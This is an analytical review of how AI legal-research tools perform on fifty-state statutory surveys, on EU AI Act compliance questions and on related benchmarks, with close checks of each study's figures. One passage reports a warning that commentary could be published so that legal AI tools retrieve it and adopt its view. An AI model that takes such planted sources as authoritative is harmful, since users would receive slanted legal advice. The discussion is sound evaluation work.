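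Stanford RegLab (2025), the research group that developed STARA, describes using it with San Francisco's City Attorney to find all the reports that the city's laws require. According to the group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, STARA covers the statutes of all fifty states but is available only in a closed trial.

### The 2026 results

Afane and colleagues put the LaborBench questions to STARA and to the survey tools in Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI.

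| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time, as published | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Standard RAG, 2024 models | 66% | 57% | 81% | 67% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The text differs in two places, giving an F1 score of 73% for answering "yes" every time and an accuracy of 70% for standard RAG. The table also labels the RAG row as the best model from the 2025 study, but Hariri and Ho's results show that it is the average across their set-ups. Their best combination reached 72%, so STARA's lead over the best earlier system was 11 points before any correction, not 17.

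The row for answering "yes" every time does not fit the others. It implies that "yes" is correct for half the questions, while the systems' results imply about 42% or 43%. For every 100 questions where the correct answer is "yes", Westlaw answered "yes" to 91 and missed 9. Its precision was 50%, so it also wrongly answered "yes" to about 91 other questions. That makes about 100 errors for every 100 questions with a true "yes". Since Westlaw was wrong on 42% of all questions, "yes" must be correct for about 42% of them.

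On that basis, answering "no" every time would be 58% accurate, the same as Westlaw. Answering "yes" every time would have an F1 score of about 59%, a little below Westlaw's 64%. Only Lexis seems to have done worse than this second baseline, although Afane and colleagues conclude that both commercial tools did.

The two tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw answered "yes" to roughly three quarters of the questions and produced 596 false positives. For example, it reported that 41 states define "employer" differently from federal law when they copy the federal thresholds. Lexis answered "yes" to fewer than a fifth of the questions and produced 97 false positives, but it missed 71% of the provisions in the answer key, and more than a third of its "no" answers were wrong.

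Westlaw's long list gives a company only limited protection against omissions, which are usually the more dangerous error. The list still omits 9% of the provisions. Someone using it would also have to read the law in about three quarters of the states, and half of that reading would be wasted.

### The food-stamp question in three states

One LaborBench question asks whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. To answer "yes", a tool must find a law that connects the two programmes, and most states have laws on related subjects that are easy to mistake for such a law.

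Alabama has such a law. STARA answered "yes" and cited the section that authorizes the deduction. Westlaw also answered "yes" but added irrelevant references. Lexis left Alabama off its list.

Alaska has no such law, but Westlaw answered "yes" and cited four provisions. They cover deductions for child support, arrangements with other states for paying benefits, recovery of overpaid unemployment benefits, and the food-stamp programme's own debt collection. All four are real and deal with related subjects, but none authorizes this deduction. A reviewer would have to read all four to find that out. STARA and Lexis both correctly answered "no" for Alaska, but Lexis listed only three states in the whole country, so its correct answer here is weak evidence of accuracy.

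STARA's mistake was in Michigan, where it found a section that lets the state share information with the federal department that runs food stamps and treated this as permission to deduct debts. Westlaw made the same kind of error in Alaska, but STARA made it much less often. On this question, STARA had two apparent false positives and Westlaw had 21. One of STARA's, for West Virginia, proved right, as did one of Westlaw's.

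A yes-or-no score can also hide a bad citation. Afane and colleagues counted New Hampshire, one of the three states on Lexis's list, as correct. But the section Lexis cited for that state exists without supporting the claim: it covers self-employment assistance and, according to Lexis's own summary, doesn't explicitly deal with food-stamp debts.

### When the number of states changes the answer

Lexis users can survey all the states at once or choose up to three. Afane and colleagues compared the two modes on 24 questions about whether states exclude elected officials, National Guard members or people in policymaking jobs from unemployment insurance. Half of Lexis's answers changed between modes, including seven of the eight about the National Guard, even though the law was the same.

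Accuracy rose from 66% (16 of 24 questions) in the full survey to 83% (20 of 24) with three states at a time, so the smaller searches must have corrected eight answers and introduced four errors. Westlaw gave the same answers in both modes, but this is not evidence of reliability because it answered "yes" every time, which was right for 17 of the 24 questions.

The benchmark used Lexis's full survey mode. Running 17 searches of up to three states each might give better results than the 64% in the table, but the evidence for this is thin because 24 questions is a small sample and Afane and colleagues found similar overall accuracy in the two modes in their early trials.

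### What the attorneys missed

STARA had 181 apparent false positives, which were provisions it reported that were not in the Labor Department's tables. Afane and colleagues checked each one against the state's code. In 135 cases, STARA was right and the attorneys had missed the provision. Another 44 were reasoning errors, many involving provisions that had expired but were still printed in the code. In the other two, STARA had cited the wrong state's law. Counting the 135 as correct raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%.

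The largest group of omissions concerned when a state will let someone keep overpaid benefits. For California, the compilation listed only financial hardship, but the statute also allows a waiver if the recipient was not at fault and recovery would be unfair, or if the employer induced the overpayment. An adviser who relied on the compilation could tell a client to repay benefits that the state might have let them keep.

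Other gaps included rules on retirement payments in 16 states and on dismissals related to alcohol or drugs in 12. Out of 31 questions, the compilation had nine gaps for Michigan and none for Arizona or Kentucky.

If about 42% of the 1,647 answers were originally "yes", the compilation contained roughly 690 of the 825 or so provisions now known, a recall of about 84%. That is respectable for fifty separate codes but much too low for an answer key. In the 2021 edition, the Labor Department's Office of Unemployment Insurance told readers that the compilation was not an official interpretation of state law and asked states to report errors.

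Whether some of the 135 omissions are errors depends on how one reads the question. Afane and colleagues credited STARA with finding a self-employment programme in Minnesota that they describe as functionally equivalent to the kind in the question, but the attorneys may have excluded it deliberately. California and Washington had laws authorizing such programmes but no active ones. The omission of the California waiver rules, however, is hard to explain except as an oversight.

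STARA also missed provisions. Of its 69 false negatives, 24 came from two questions, one about searching for part-time work and one about insurance for employees of nonprofit organizations. States word these rules in many ways, so the keyword filters removed some of them before they reached the model. Others were only in regulations, which STARA did not search. The filters are optional, but switching them off requires more computing.

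### How fair the comparison was

Daniel Ho, one of STARA's developers, helped run the test. He co-wrote the LaborBench paper, the STARA paper and the comparison, an overlap that Afane and colleagues acknowledge. Afane and colleagues also decided which of STARA's apparent errors were really the attorneys' errors. Their paper quotes the statutes in several of these cases, so readers can check those decisions.

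STARA had more expert preparation and more time than its competitors. The researchers knew the question types when they wrote its keyword filters, and the full benchmark took days to run. STARA takes about 50 minutes to answer one question across fifty states when it runs four tasks at once. This is still quick compared with six months of lawyers' time, but ordinary Westlaw or Lexis customers don't get the filters or the computing.

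Westlaw also received less information, because its tool accepts only 300 characters of input, while Lexis accepts 5,000. For a question on farm workers, STARA and Lexis received more than 1,500 characters explaining what counts as farm labour and which differences from federal law matter. Westlaw received only the federal thresholds and the question. In another example in the paper's appendix, the question for STARA and Lexis is whether a state has specific provisions on alcohol and drugs, but the question for Westlaw is whether a state considers employers other than the last one in cases of gross misconduct. This may be a mistake in the appendix and not in the test, but if Westlaw really received that prompt, its answers to the alcohol and drugs question are meaningless.

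The character limit doesn't explain all of Westlaw's errors. The food-stamp question fits easily into 300 characters, and Westlaw still wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states. On another question, it described voluntary payments that Tennessee employers can make to lower their tax rate, with a 120-day deadline and rules on refunds. The statute it cited contains none of this, and a longer prompt probably wouldn't have prevented it from inventing these details.

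Only STARA's score got the benefit of the corrected answer key, so the 92% should not be set beside Westlaw's 58%. An upper limit on what the same 135 corrections could do for Westlaw is easy to calculate. At best, Westlaw had answered "yes" to all 135 questions and would gain a point for each:

135 / 1,647 ≈ 8.2 percentage points

Its accuracy would then be about 66%, still far below STARA's. Each of the 135 to which it had answered "no" would instead become a new error. Lexis could gain less because it had only 97 apparent false positives. Even if all 97 were among the 135, it would have missed the other 38, for a net gain of (97 − 38) / 1,647, or about 3.6 points, bringing its accuracy to roughly 68%.

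These limits leave out any provisions that Westlaw found but both the attorneys and STARA missed. Spot checks suggest there are not many. Across five questions, Afane and colleagues found that 11 of Westlaw's 84 apparent false positives were correct. If the same share held for all 596 apparent false positives, about 78 would be correct, a difference of less than five points.

The corrected score for STARA is probably somewhat too high. Afane and colleagues rechecked only the cases where STARA and the compilation disagreed, so a provision that both had missed still counts as a correct "no". Both found nothing on about 770 questions. If they missed a provision on 5% of these, STARA's accuracy falls by a little over two points. Even then, its lead over the commercial tools is too large for the flaws in the comparison to explain. It is much less certain how far the result extends beyond unemployment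 insurance, where states draft their laws around a common federal model.

### Other evidence on surveys

Few independent tests cover these surveys. In Vals AI's July 2025 comparison, scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction than on the rest, although ChatGPT's was no lower. Only one question asked for a fifty-state survey. Counsel Stack timed out on it, and Alexi summarized a secondary source without looking up the law in every state. ChatGPT and the human lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited only a handful of public sources, so someone relying on either answer would have had to find the statutes for most states themselves.

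Newer models may do better than the products in these tests. The nearest evidence is from Drozdov and colleagues, who tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on American legal research, though not on state surveys. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gave a fully correct and properly sourced answer to 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. The models averaged 20% on questions that required reconciling several authorities and 30% on the others. Surveys often require this too, because a state's rule may be split across a definition, a main provision and an exception.

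Researchers who use models for legal surveys tend to check every row. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a dataset of 587 legal provisions, 471 of them extracted with a model's help. A researcher verified each proposed entry, and a second researcher had to approve any entry flagged as low-confidence. For laws in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, the team used one model to translate the text and another to translate it back, then sent significant differences to a person. These checks are good at catching wrong entries but less effective at catching omissions.

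## Telling binding law from guidance, commentary and expired text

A statutory survey searches only one kind of source, but many pipelines also search the open web, where binding rules, official guidance and commentary appear together. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, is a good example because so many organizations have published explanations of it. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm note, ranks three of the official sources. The Act creates binding obligations. The European Commission's guidelines interpret them but are not binding. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but doing so is not conclusive evidence that they comply. Orrick's own note ranks below all three. A pipeline that quotes all four accurately can still mislead readers by presenting them as equally authoritative.

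### How a source loses its rank

The problem can start with search. Keyword and vector search both rank passages higher when they resemble the question, and explanatory pages usually resemble questions more than laws do. The FAQ on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site, includes "Will the AI Act apply to the systems already used on the market?", which is close to what a company would type. The main provision on the subject, Article 111(2), begins "Without prejudice to the application of Article 5" and refers to several other parts of the Act. The FAQ will probably rank higher, and a pipeline that finds a clear answer there may never retrieve the law.

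The software also cuts documents into passages, which can separate a sentence from the heading that shows what kind of text it is. EU laws open with recitals, which give the reasons for the law but impose no duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its first recital describes the Act before the amendment and gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the Act's rules will apply. A later provision moves some duties to 2 August 2028. A pipeline that ranks official, binding and recent documents highest would favour the recital and give a date a year too early for those duties.

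An agent taking notes can then merge the law with commentary on it. Suppose it writes, "Chatbots are limited-risk systems and must disclose that they are AI (Article 50)." The "limited-risk" label comes from commentary and the disclosure duty from the Act, but the citation appears to cover both. The next agent sees only the note, so it can't tell which part is law.

### The "limited risk" label

Many explanations of the AI Act describe a pyramid with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Council of the EU, one of the two institutions that passed the Act, lists chatbots under "limited risk" on its web page *Artificial intelligence*. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also uses the label, although its introduction groups customer-service chatbots with spam filters. Scholars use it too, for example in *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm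 under the EU AI Act* (2026).

The Act prohibits certain practices and defines a class of high-risk systems, but it has no legal category called "limited risk". Chatbots come under Article 50, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The article applies to "certain AI systems" and doesn't assign them a risk level.

Searching the Act for the label can mislead an agent further. The phrase "only limited risks" appears in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, but it describes narrow procedural tasks, such as finding duplicates among a large number of applications. An agent could cite this passage as proof that the category exists, or tell a company with a duplicate-finding tool that it has the same duties as the owner of a chatbot.

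In many answers the label does no harm, because a chatbot has to identify itself whatever it is called. But the pyramid diagram can mislead people. Modulos, a vendor with a commercial interest in compliance problems, points out that the diagram implies one level per system, while a single system can trigger several sets of duties. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk because it is used in recruitment and also fall under Article 50. Someone who classifies it only as high-risk will miss the Article 50 duty to tell applicants that they are talking to a machine.

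Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, included the label in a test of eight AI assistants. One question asked for all the risk categories in the Act, and an answer that used "limited risk" had to make clear that the term has no legal definition. Each assistant answered twice, under different conditions, and a model judge marked each answer three times. Of the resulting 48 judgments, 33 were fails. (The paper's text gives the total as 42, but some questions have more failures than that, so 48 must be right.)

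The 48 judgments cover only 16 answers, so the result corresponds to about 11 failed answers if the judge was consistent. They all respond to one question, and its wording encourages the error by implying that the Act has a tidy list of categories. An answer that used the Service Desk's label for the same level, "transparency risk", would apparently have passed, although that is not a category in the Act either.

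### Expired and amended law

A source can also lose its legal force while its text stays in print. Some of STARA's errors on unemployment insurance came from such provisions. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly unemployment benefits, STARA reported a method based on weekly wages and quoted the section that contains it. The quotation included the words "benefit years beginning before October 1, 2000", so the search had found the date limit, but the model didn't apply it.

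The Indiana error, by contrast, arose only in the final classification. STARA's explanation correctly stated that Indiana "historically used" a method based on the highest-paid quarter, for claims filed before July 2012, but its answer was still "yes". Afane and colleagues acknowledge that their question didn't specify whether expired provisions should count, and they recommend that survey questions state the period they cover and how to treat old rules that remain in the code. Deleting such rules from the database would be a mistake, because a dispute over a 2011 claim in Indiana may still depend on one.

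By contrast, many of the AI Act's duties have not started yet, and the EU has moved the dates. The amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. The new dates below come from its text. The old ones also appear in Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| Duties | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
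| High-risk systems covered by EU product laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

A pipeline that reads the Act as published in 2024 will get all three dates wrong, even though it quotes binding law word for word. Web pages can also be out of date. An old copy of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2027 for the full roll-out, while the updated version gives 2 August 2028. The versions have the same title, and a search index can contain both.

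An updated page may still contain outdated information. In late August 2026, the Service Desk's FAQ gave the new dates in one answer but used an old date in another. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. For recruitment systems, those duties now begin on 2 December 2027. The FAQ still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, so a company relying on it to plan a January 2027 launch would wrongly conclude that its recruitment system could not qualify for the exemption.

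The same answer contained a more dangerous error. It gave 31 December 2030 as the date from which the Act will apply to existing high-risk systems used by public authorities, but the legal deadline is 2 August 2030. The later date is for certain large-scale EU IT systems and may have been copied from the FAQ's discussion of them just above. An authority that relied on the FAQ would be almost five months late.

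A wrong paragraph number can also lead to a wrong deadline. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, another FAQ, cites Article 50(2) for the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. That duty is in Article 50(1), and paragraph 2 covers the marking of AI-generated content. The extension to 2 December 2026 applies only to paragraph 2. In autumn 2026, a pipeline that combined this FAQ with the amending regulation could have told the owner of an existing chatbot that they still had time to add the notice, although the duty had applied since August.

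The phrase "in force" also causes errors, because EU laws often enter into force long before their duties apply, as the toy regulation did. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a legal blog post, avoids the phrase for this reason. The Service Desk's FAQ, however, describes the high-risk duties as entering into force in December 2027 and August 2028, which are the dates they start to apply.

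Tests of AI assistants go out of date in the same way. Virgolin and colleagues based their test on the law as of 1 May 2026 but continued testing until about mid-August, so an assistant with web search could have found the amended rules and lost marks for using them. One of their questions concerns high-risk systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026, a cut-off that no longer applies.

### Rules outside the statutes

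Searching only statutes keeps other material from being mistaken for statute, but it misses rules that appear elsewhere. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, unemployed people can meet the requirement to look for work by seeking part-time jobs, and Afane and colleagues report that this rule exists only in regulations or agency policy. STARA's statute-only search missed the rule, so the tool answered "no". That would have been correct if the question were only about statutes, but people claiming benefits need to know what the state allows.

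The Labor Department's lawyers marked such entries "R" for regulation or "I" for interpretation. A single letter is enough to record the rank of the source, which a plain yes-or-no answer leaves out. But the tables don't cite the underlying authority, so a reader who sees an "R" still has to find the regulation.

### Following references between levels of authority

A pipeline that searches several levels of authority has to track how they connect. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces a test of this called RegOps-Bench. It uses 12 Korean documents, most of them on government-funded research, with 718 articles at five levels: statutes, executive decrees, executive rules, administrative notices and a practitioner's manual. An answer about research spending may need an obligation from a statute,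 its conditions from a decree and a spending limit from a notice. Three of the documents are decoys that use similar vocabulary but don't apply.

The researchers turned these documents into a map of articles and the links between them. Korean legislation uses standard phrases for references, so ordinary software could extract the links without a language model. For example, the phrase "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" creates a link from the statute down to the decree. The map records each link's type, which distinguishes delegating a decision to a decree from merely mentioning the decree.

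The test has 231 questions. Ju and Lee took 56 from a Korean funding agency's official FAQ and had Gemini 3 Flash write the other 175, based on those 56. The easiest questions usually need one article, while the hardest combine conditions with references across several documents or with other complications, such as penalties.

The RefWalk system first has a model extract the question's topic and conditions, such as who is asking, when and how much money is involved. It then prepares three queries: the original question, the extracted topic and conditions, and a combination of the two. It uses the combined query to fetch 50 candidate articles, then follows links from up to ten of them to find articles the search missed. It reduces the scores of these added articles by 30% because they are indirect evidence.

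Next, a second model ranks all the candidates separately for each query, and RefWalk scores each article as 1 / (60 + its best rank). Suppose an exception ranks first for one query and 40th for the other two, while a general article ranks tenth for all three. Adding the scores from all three rankings, as is usual, puts the general article ahead, at 0.043 to 0.036. RefWalk's method puts the exception ahead, at 0.016 to 0.014. This suits legal questions, where a decisive exception may match only one way of describing the problem.

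RefWalk also multiplies the score of any passage from the manual by 0.7, to favour binding rules over guidance. This penalty is much harsher than the "soft tie-break" Ju and Lee describe. A manual passage that ranks first scores 0.7 / 61, or about 0.0115, slightly less than an ordinary article in 27th place. Only the top ten passages reach the model that writes the answer, so manual passages will rarely reach it. The penalty also doesn't distinguish between the four levels above the manual, so it doesn't help the system rank a statute above a notice.

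Finally, the model has to write its answer as a list of rules with claims under each one, instead of writing freely and adding citations afterwards. This gives a reviewer one place to check each claim, though it can't guarantee that the rule supports the claim. The software could also easily print each rule's level of authority beside the rule.

Ju and Lee compared RefWalk with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, using the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the answers.

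| System | Cited articles that were in the answer key | Articles in the answer key that the system cited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 52% | 51% |
| RefWalk with free-form answers | 57% | 56% |
| RefWalk with claims listed by rule | 68% | 54% |

Better search improved both figures a little. The rule-by-rule format then removed many wrong citations, but also a few right ones. A stronger model did not solve the problem by itself. With ordinary retrieval, only 53% of the articles Gemini 3.1 Pro cited were in the answer key, and RefWalk raised this to 66%.

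Ju and Lee consider this a good tradeoff because they think a false citation is far more dangerous than a missing one. That is debatable for compliance work, because a reviewer can open a cited article and see that it is irrelevant, but can't tell from the answer that the system missed a spending limit. RefWalk retrieved all the required articles for 90% of the easiest questions and only 11% of the hardest, although no other system they tested did better.

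The sharp drop may partly reflect how the researchers made the questions. On the generated questions, RefWalk's F1 score for citations fell from 87% at the easiest level to 30% at the hardest. On the real questions, it was 47% at the easiest level and 53% at the hardest. Only 20 real questions fall in the two hardest levels, so those figures are rough, but they show no similar drop. The hardest generated questions also had almost seven articles each in the answer key, compared with fewer than four for the real ones. Four practitioners reviewed a sample, and for about a quarter of the generated questions, at least two of them agreed that the key included unnecessary articles. A good answer therefore probably didn't need some of the citations counted as missing.

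Ju and Lee ran the same systems on 100 questions about American health-privacy rules, which have a flatter structure. Every search method found at least 90% of the required articles, including simple keyword search, which had found only 35% in the Korean documents. High scores on a single handbook or regulation are therefore weak evidence that a pipeline can handle a statute whose details are in decrees and notices. RefWalk may also be hard to apply elsewhere because it depends on standard phrases for references. Ju and Lee expect more trouble in fields that rely on court decisions.

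### Which sources the answers rely on

None of these tests directly measures how often an AI answer presents guidance or commentary as binding law. Virgolin and colleagues checked whether answers listed the right articles of the AI Act. They didn't ask competitors to disclose what their systems had retrieved, so nobody can tell whether "limited risk" came from a web page or from a model's training. Ju and Lee's documents include no private commentary. Zhou and colleagues' 27 error types do include errors about legal hierarchy. A direct audit would label the source of each claim as law, guidance or commentary, then check whether the answer makes that status clear.

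The choice of sources also gives publishers some influence over the answers. In the newsletter *AI & Law Stuff*, Charlotin (2026) warns that people could publish commentary on an unsettled question so that legal AI tools find it and adopt its view. In his example, the influence may have been unintended. French lawyers disagree about which of two bodies would review a budget adopted by ordinance, and much of the debate is in paywalled journals. When Charlotin put the question to AI models, they relied heavily on one freely available blog post. Some answers mentioned that the question was unsettled, especially when he asked in French. Most answers also cited a post with the opposite conclusion, but rarely used it for more than background.

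This anecdote covers only one question and doesn't show how common the problem is. Charlotin also thinks it is hard to distinguish a helpful contribution from manipulation. He suggests considering whether the writer has a stake in the outcome, whether the piece appeared before the debate had really begun, and how much authority the writer has. A government FAQ could have a particularly strong effect on models trained to prefer authoritative sources, even if it was meant only to explain the law.

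## Applying a rule to the facts to give compliance advice

Once a pipeline has found the binding text, it must then determine what that text requires of a particular company. Lawyers usually start by classifying the people and products involved, because laws impose different duties on, for example, manufacturers and importers. They then check whether the facts meet the conditions that trigger the rule, look for exceptions, and state who must do what and by when. A mistake in classification usually makes the advice wrong, even if every later step is sound.

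The EU's AI Act defines two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes both definitions correctly and notes that one company can hold both roles. A few lines later, it describes deployers as "those who design, code, train, and sell AI systems", which is roughly the definition of a provider. A pipeline that retrieved only the later passage could give a software vendor the wrong list of duties.

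### The gas-supply contractor

Answering one question in the AI Act test by Virgolin and colleagues takes all of these steps. In the question, a private contractor supplies a region's gas for the local government. The contractor has licensed a vendor's AI system, fine-tuned it (trained it further) with local data and started using it under its own brand. The question is which parts of the Act the contractor should read to classify the system and itself, and whether the contractor needs a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people's rights.

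The first step is to classify the system. Under Article 6(2), the uses listed in Annex III are generally high-risk, and point 2 of that annex covers critical infrastructure, including gas supply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the classification depends on a system's use, not its technology. The Austrian regulator RTR adds that an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component.

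The question doesn't say what the contractor's system does, and a careful adviser would ask about this first. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the European Commission's draft guidelines. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is a safety component. A tool that predicts when gas pipelines will need maintenance is not, because it doesn't control safety functions and the existing safety systems work without it. If the contractor has licensed a maintenance tool, the system is probably not high-risk and most of the remaining analysis doesn't apply.

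If the system is high-risk, the adviser next needs to classify the contractor. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market counts as its provider and takes on the duties in Article 16. Making a "substantial modification" to the system has the same effect. Lawyers could argue about whether fine-tuning on local data is substantial, but the rebranding is enough to make the contractor the provider. The vendor then stops being the provider of that system, though it generally has to supply technical documentation and disclose known limitations. A contract can allocate the obligations differently, so the adviser also needs to read the licence.

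The contractor also uses the system, which makes it a deployer. Its duties, summarized in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, include following the instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee the system, keeping logs for at least six months, and reporting risks and incidents.

Whether the contractor needs an impact assessment depends on an exception. The test uses the version of the law reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, which requires private companies that provide public services to carry out an assessment before deploying a high-risk system from Annex III. The contractor fits this description, but the same sentence of the law exempts systems in the area covered by point 2 of the annex, so the contractor doesn't need an assessment. A pipeline that stopped after matching the contractor to the description would give the wrong answer.

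The advice also needs to include the date the contractor's duties would begin, which is 2 December 2027, the same as for other Annex III systems. If the system is already in use by then, it may be exempt, but McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law-firm note, says that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A good memo would mention that it isn't obvious whether that rule covers a private contractor working for a local government.

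Most of the AI assistants in the test failed this question, and 39 of the 48 judgments were negative. Virgolin and colleagues attribute the failures to answers that left out the deployer's duties in Article 26, which a criterion required along with the provider's duties in Article 16. The assistant with the best overall score gave only the provider's duties. A contractor who followed that advice might prepare the technical documentation but never assign anyone to oversee the system in daily use.

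Virgolin and colleagues count this among the more objective failures. However, the user asked what to read to learn about the *classifications*, and Article 26 is about duties, so an assistant could answer the question exactly and still fail. The criterion is sensible for real compliance advice, because a contractor who asks how the law classifies it presumably wants to know what it has to do.

### The regenold challenge

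The gas question comes from a public challenge that the German consultancy regenold ran in 2026. The challenge had 110 open questions about the AI Act, each with up to five criteria for a correct answer. Five specialist assistants took part. Three came from Pharos Labs, Ansvar AI and Antifragile AI, and the other two came from a company and a university lab that chose to remain anonymous.

Virgolin and colleagues compared them with three general-purpose systems: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with basic RAG (five excerpts from the Act for each question), and an unnamed model from early 2025 with built-in search.

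The loose score is the share of all criteria that a system's answers met. The strict score is the share of questions whose answers met every criterion.

In "easy mode", the assistants received each question on its own. In "hard mode", each question followed a long invented conversation about the Act. After the assistant replied, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked the question again, and only the second answer counted.

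| Assistant | Loose score, easy mode | Strict score, easy mode | Strict score, hard mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 95.1% | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with basic RAG | 95.4% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Pharos Labs | 95.4% | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 94.4% | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Antifragile AI | 89.7% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Anonymous company | 88.7% | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Unnamed model with search | 83.8% | 70.9% | 76.7% |
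| Anonymous university lab | 71.5% | 62.7% | 61.8% |

Each question counts for 0.9 percentage points of the strict score, so the top four were nearly tied in easy mode. GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval, which takes little effort to build, met every criterion on about 89% of the questions in both modes. None of the specialists matched it in hard mode.

The specialists do better in the official ranking, which uses the geometric mean of eight measures that also cover citations, conciseness, tone and speed. Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three general-purpose systems on this score. In easy mode, the scores calculated from the published measures are about 92% for Pharos Labs, 87% for Ansvar AI and 84% for GPT-5.5 with retrieval.

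Almost all of that lead comes from the two measures of conciseness. Without them, all three systems would score between 94% and 95%. Short answers with few citations are easier for a reviewer to check, but the ranking is not evidence that the two specialists were better at legal analysis.

The simulated objection lowered scores less than Virgolin and colleagues expected. GPT-5.5 with web search lost about four points, while two of the weaker systems gained about five, apparently because the objection gave them a second attempt. The objection was also vague, so it didn't test how the assistants respond to a client who pushes for a specific wrong answer, for example by insisting "we only use the system, so we can't be the provider."

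### What the challenge counted as an error

Regenold paid for the whole challenge and wrote the questions and the criteria. One person wrote the criteria and a second reviewed them. The company approached about 50 businesses, university labs and individuals, and five agreed to take part. Contestants could ask for anonymity after seeing their results, and the two that did so finished last. The challenge is therefore weak evidence about specialist compliance tools in general.

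Some answers failed because they were worded cautiously. Assistants failed two questions most often, with 45 and 43 fails out of 48. Both asked whether certain supporting tools, such as one that removes duplicate records, are high-risk when they assist with a use listed in Annex III. The criteria required a clear "no", so "not necessarily" failed. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

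"Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, because the exemption for these supporting tools doesn't apply to a system that profiles people. The invented conversation in hard mode includes this point, yet assistants that had read it lost marks for not giving a flat "no". A company whose tool removes duplicate job applications and also profiles the applicants could get into trouble by relying on the approved answer. But accepting the cautious answers to both questions would add at most 1.8 points to any system's strict score, which would not change the overall findings.

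The scoring also missed some errors. An answer that met every criterion and then added a false statement would get full marks, as Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge. A human reviewer agreed with the model judge on all 50 judgments checked, but this only shows that the judge applied the criteria as written, not that the criteria were right.

Averaged over all the assistants, the strict failure rate was 31% on questions rated hard and about 16% on the others. The hard questions also had about twice as many criteria as the easy ones, which probably explains much of the gap. Legal advice has the same problem, because each extra step between the rule and the advice can introduce an error.

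Tests with fixed answers also tend to avoid unsettled legal questions, such as whether the contractor's fine-tuning is a substantial modification. Finck (2026) argues in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* that no existing benchmark can evaluate this kind of interpretation, which is the core of legal work, and that most tests measure supporting tasks instead.

### Agreement with legal experts

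A compliance assessment determines whether a particular system, as described in its documents, meets the rules. By some estimates, assessing one system under the AI Act takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models reach the same conclusions as people with legal training.

Real documentation is mostly confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including some for gas delivery, hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, on subjects such as risk management and human oversight. The researchers told the model to include violations in two thirds of the excerpts. A group of six law students, law graduates and lawyers then rated how likely the excerpts were to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5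 (very likely). Three of the six rated each excerpt.

Ten models rated the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's scores with the median of the three human scores. Their main measure is a weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-point gap four times as heavily as a one-point gap. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.863, GPT-5 reached 0.849, and o3-mini was lowest at 0.624. Gemini was within one point of the human median on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

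The humans agreed with each other less than those figures might suggest. Their agreement was 0.651 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring system, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that saw no problem would count as agreeing perfectly, even if the person who gave it a 1 had found a real violation. (The two figures use different formulas, and the median smooths out individual quirks, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were more consistent than the people.)

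Some models were too lenient, which is more dangerous than being too strict for a company checking whether it can launch a product. o3-mini scored 54% of the excerpts above the human median and only 2% below it. GPT-4o was also lenient. Asking it to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced the leniency but made its scores agree less well with the experts' on every other measure.

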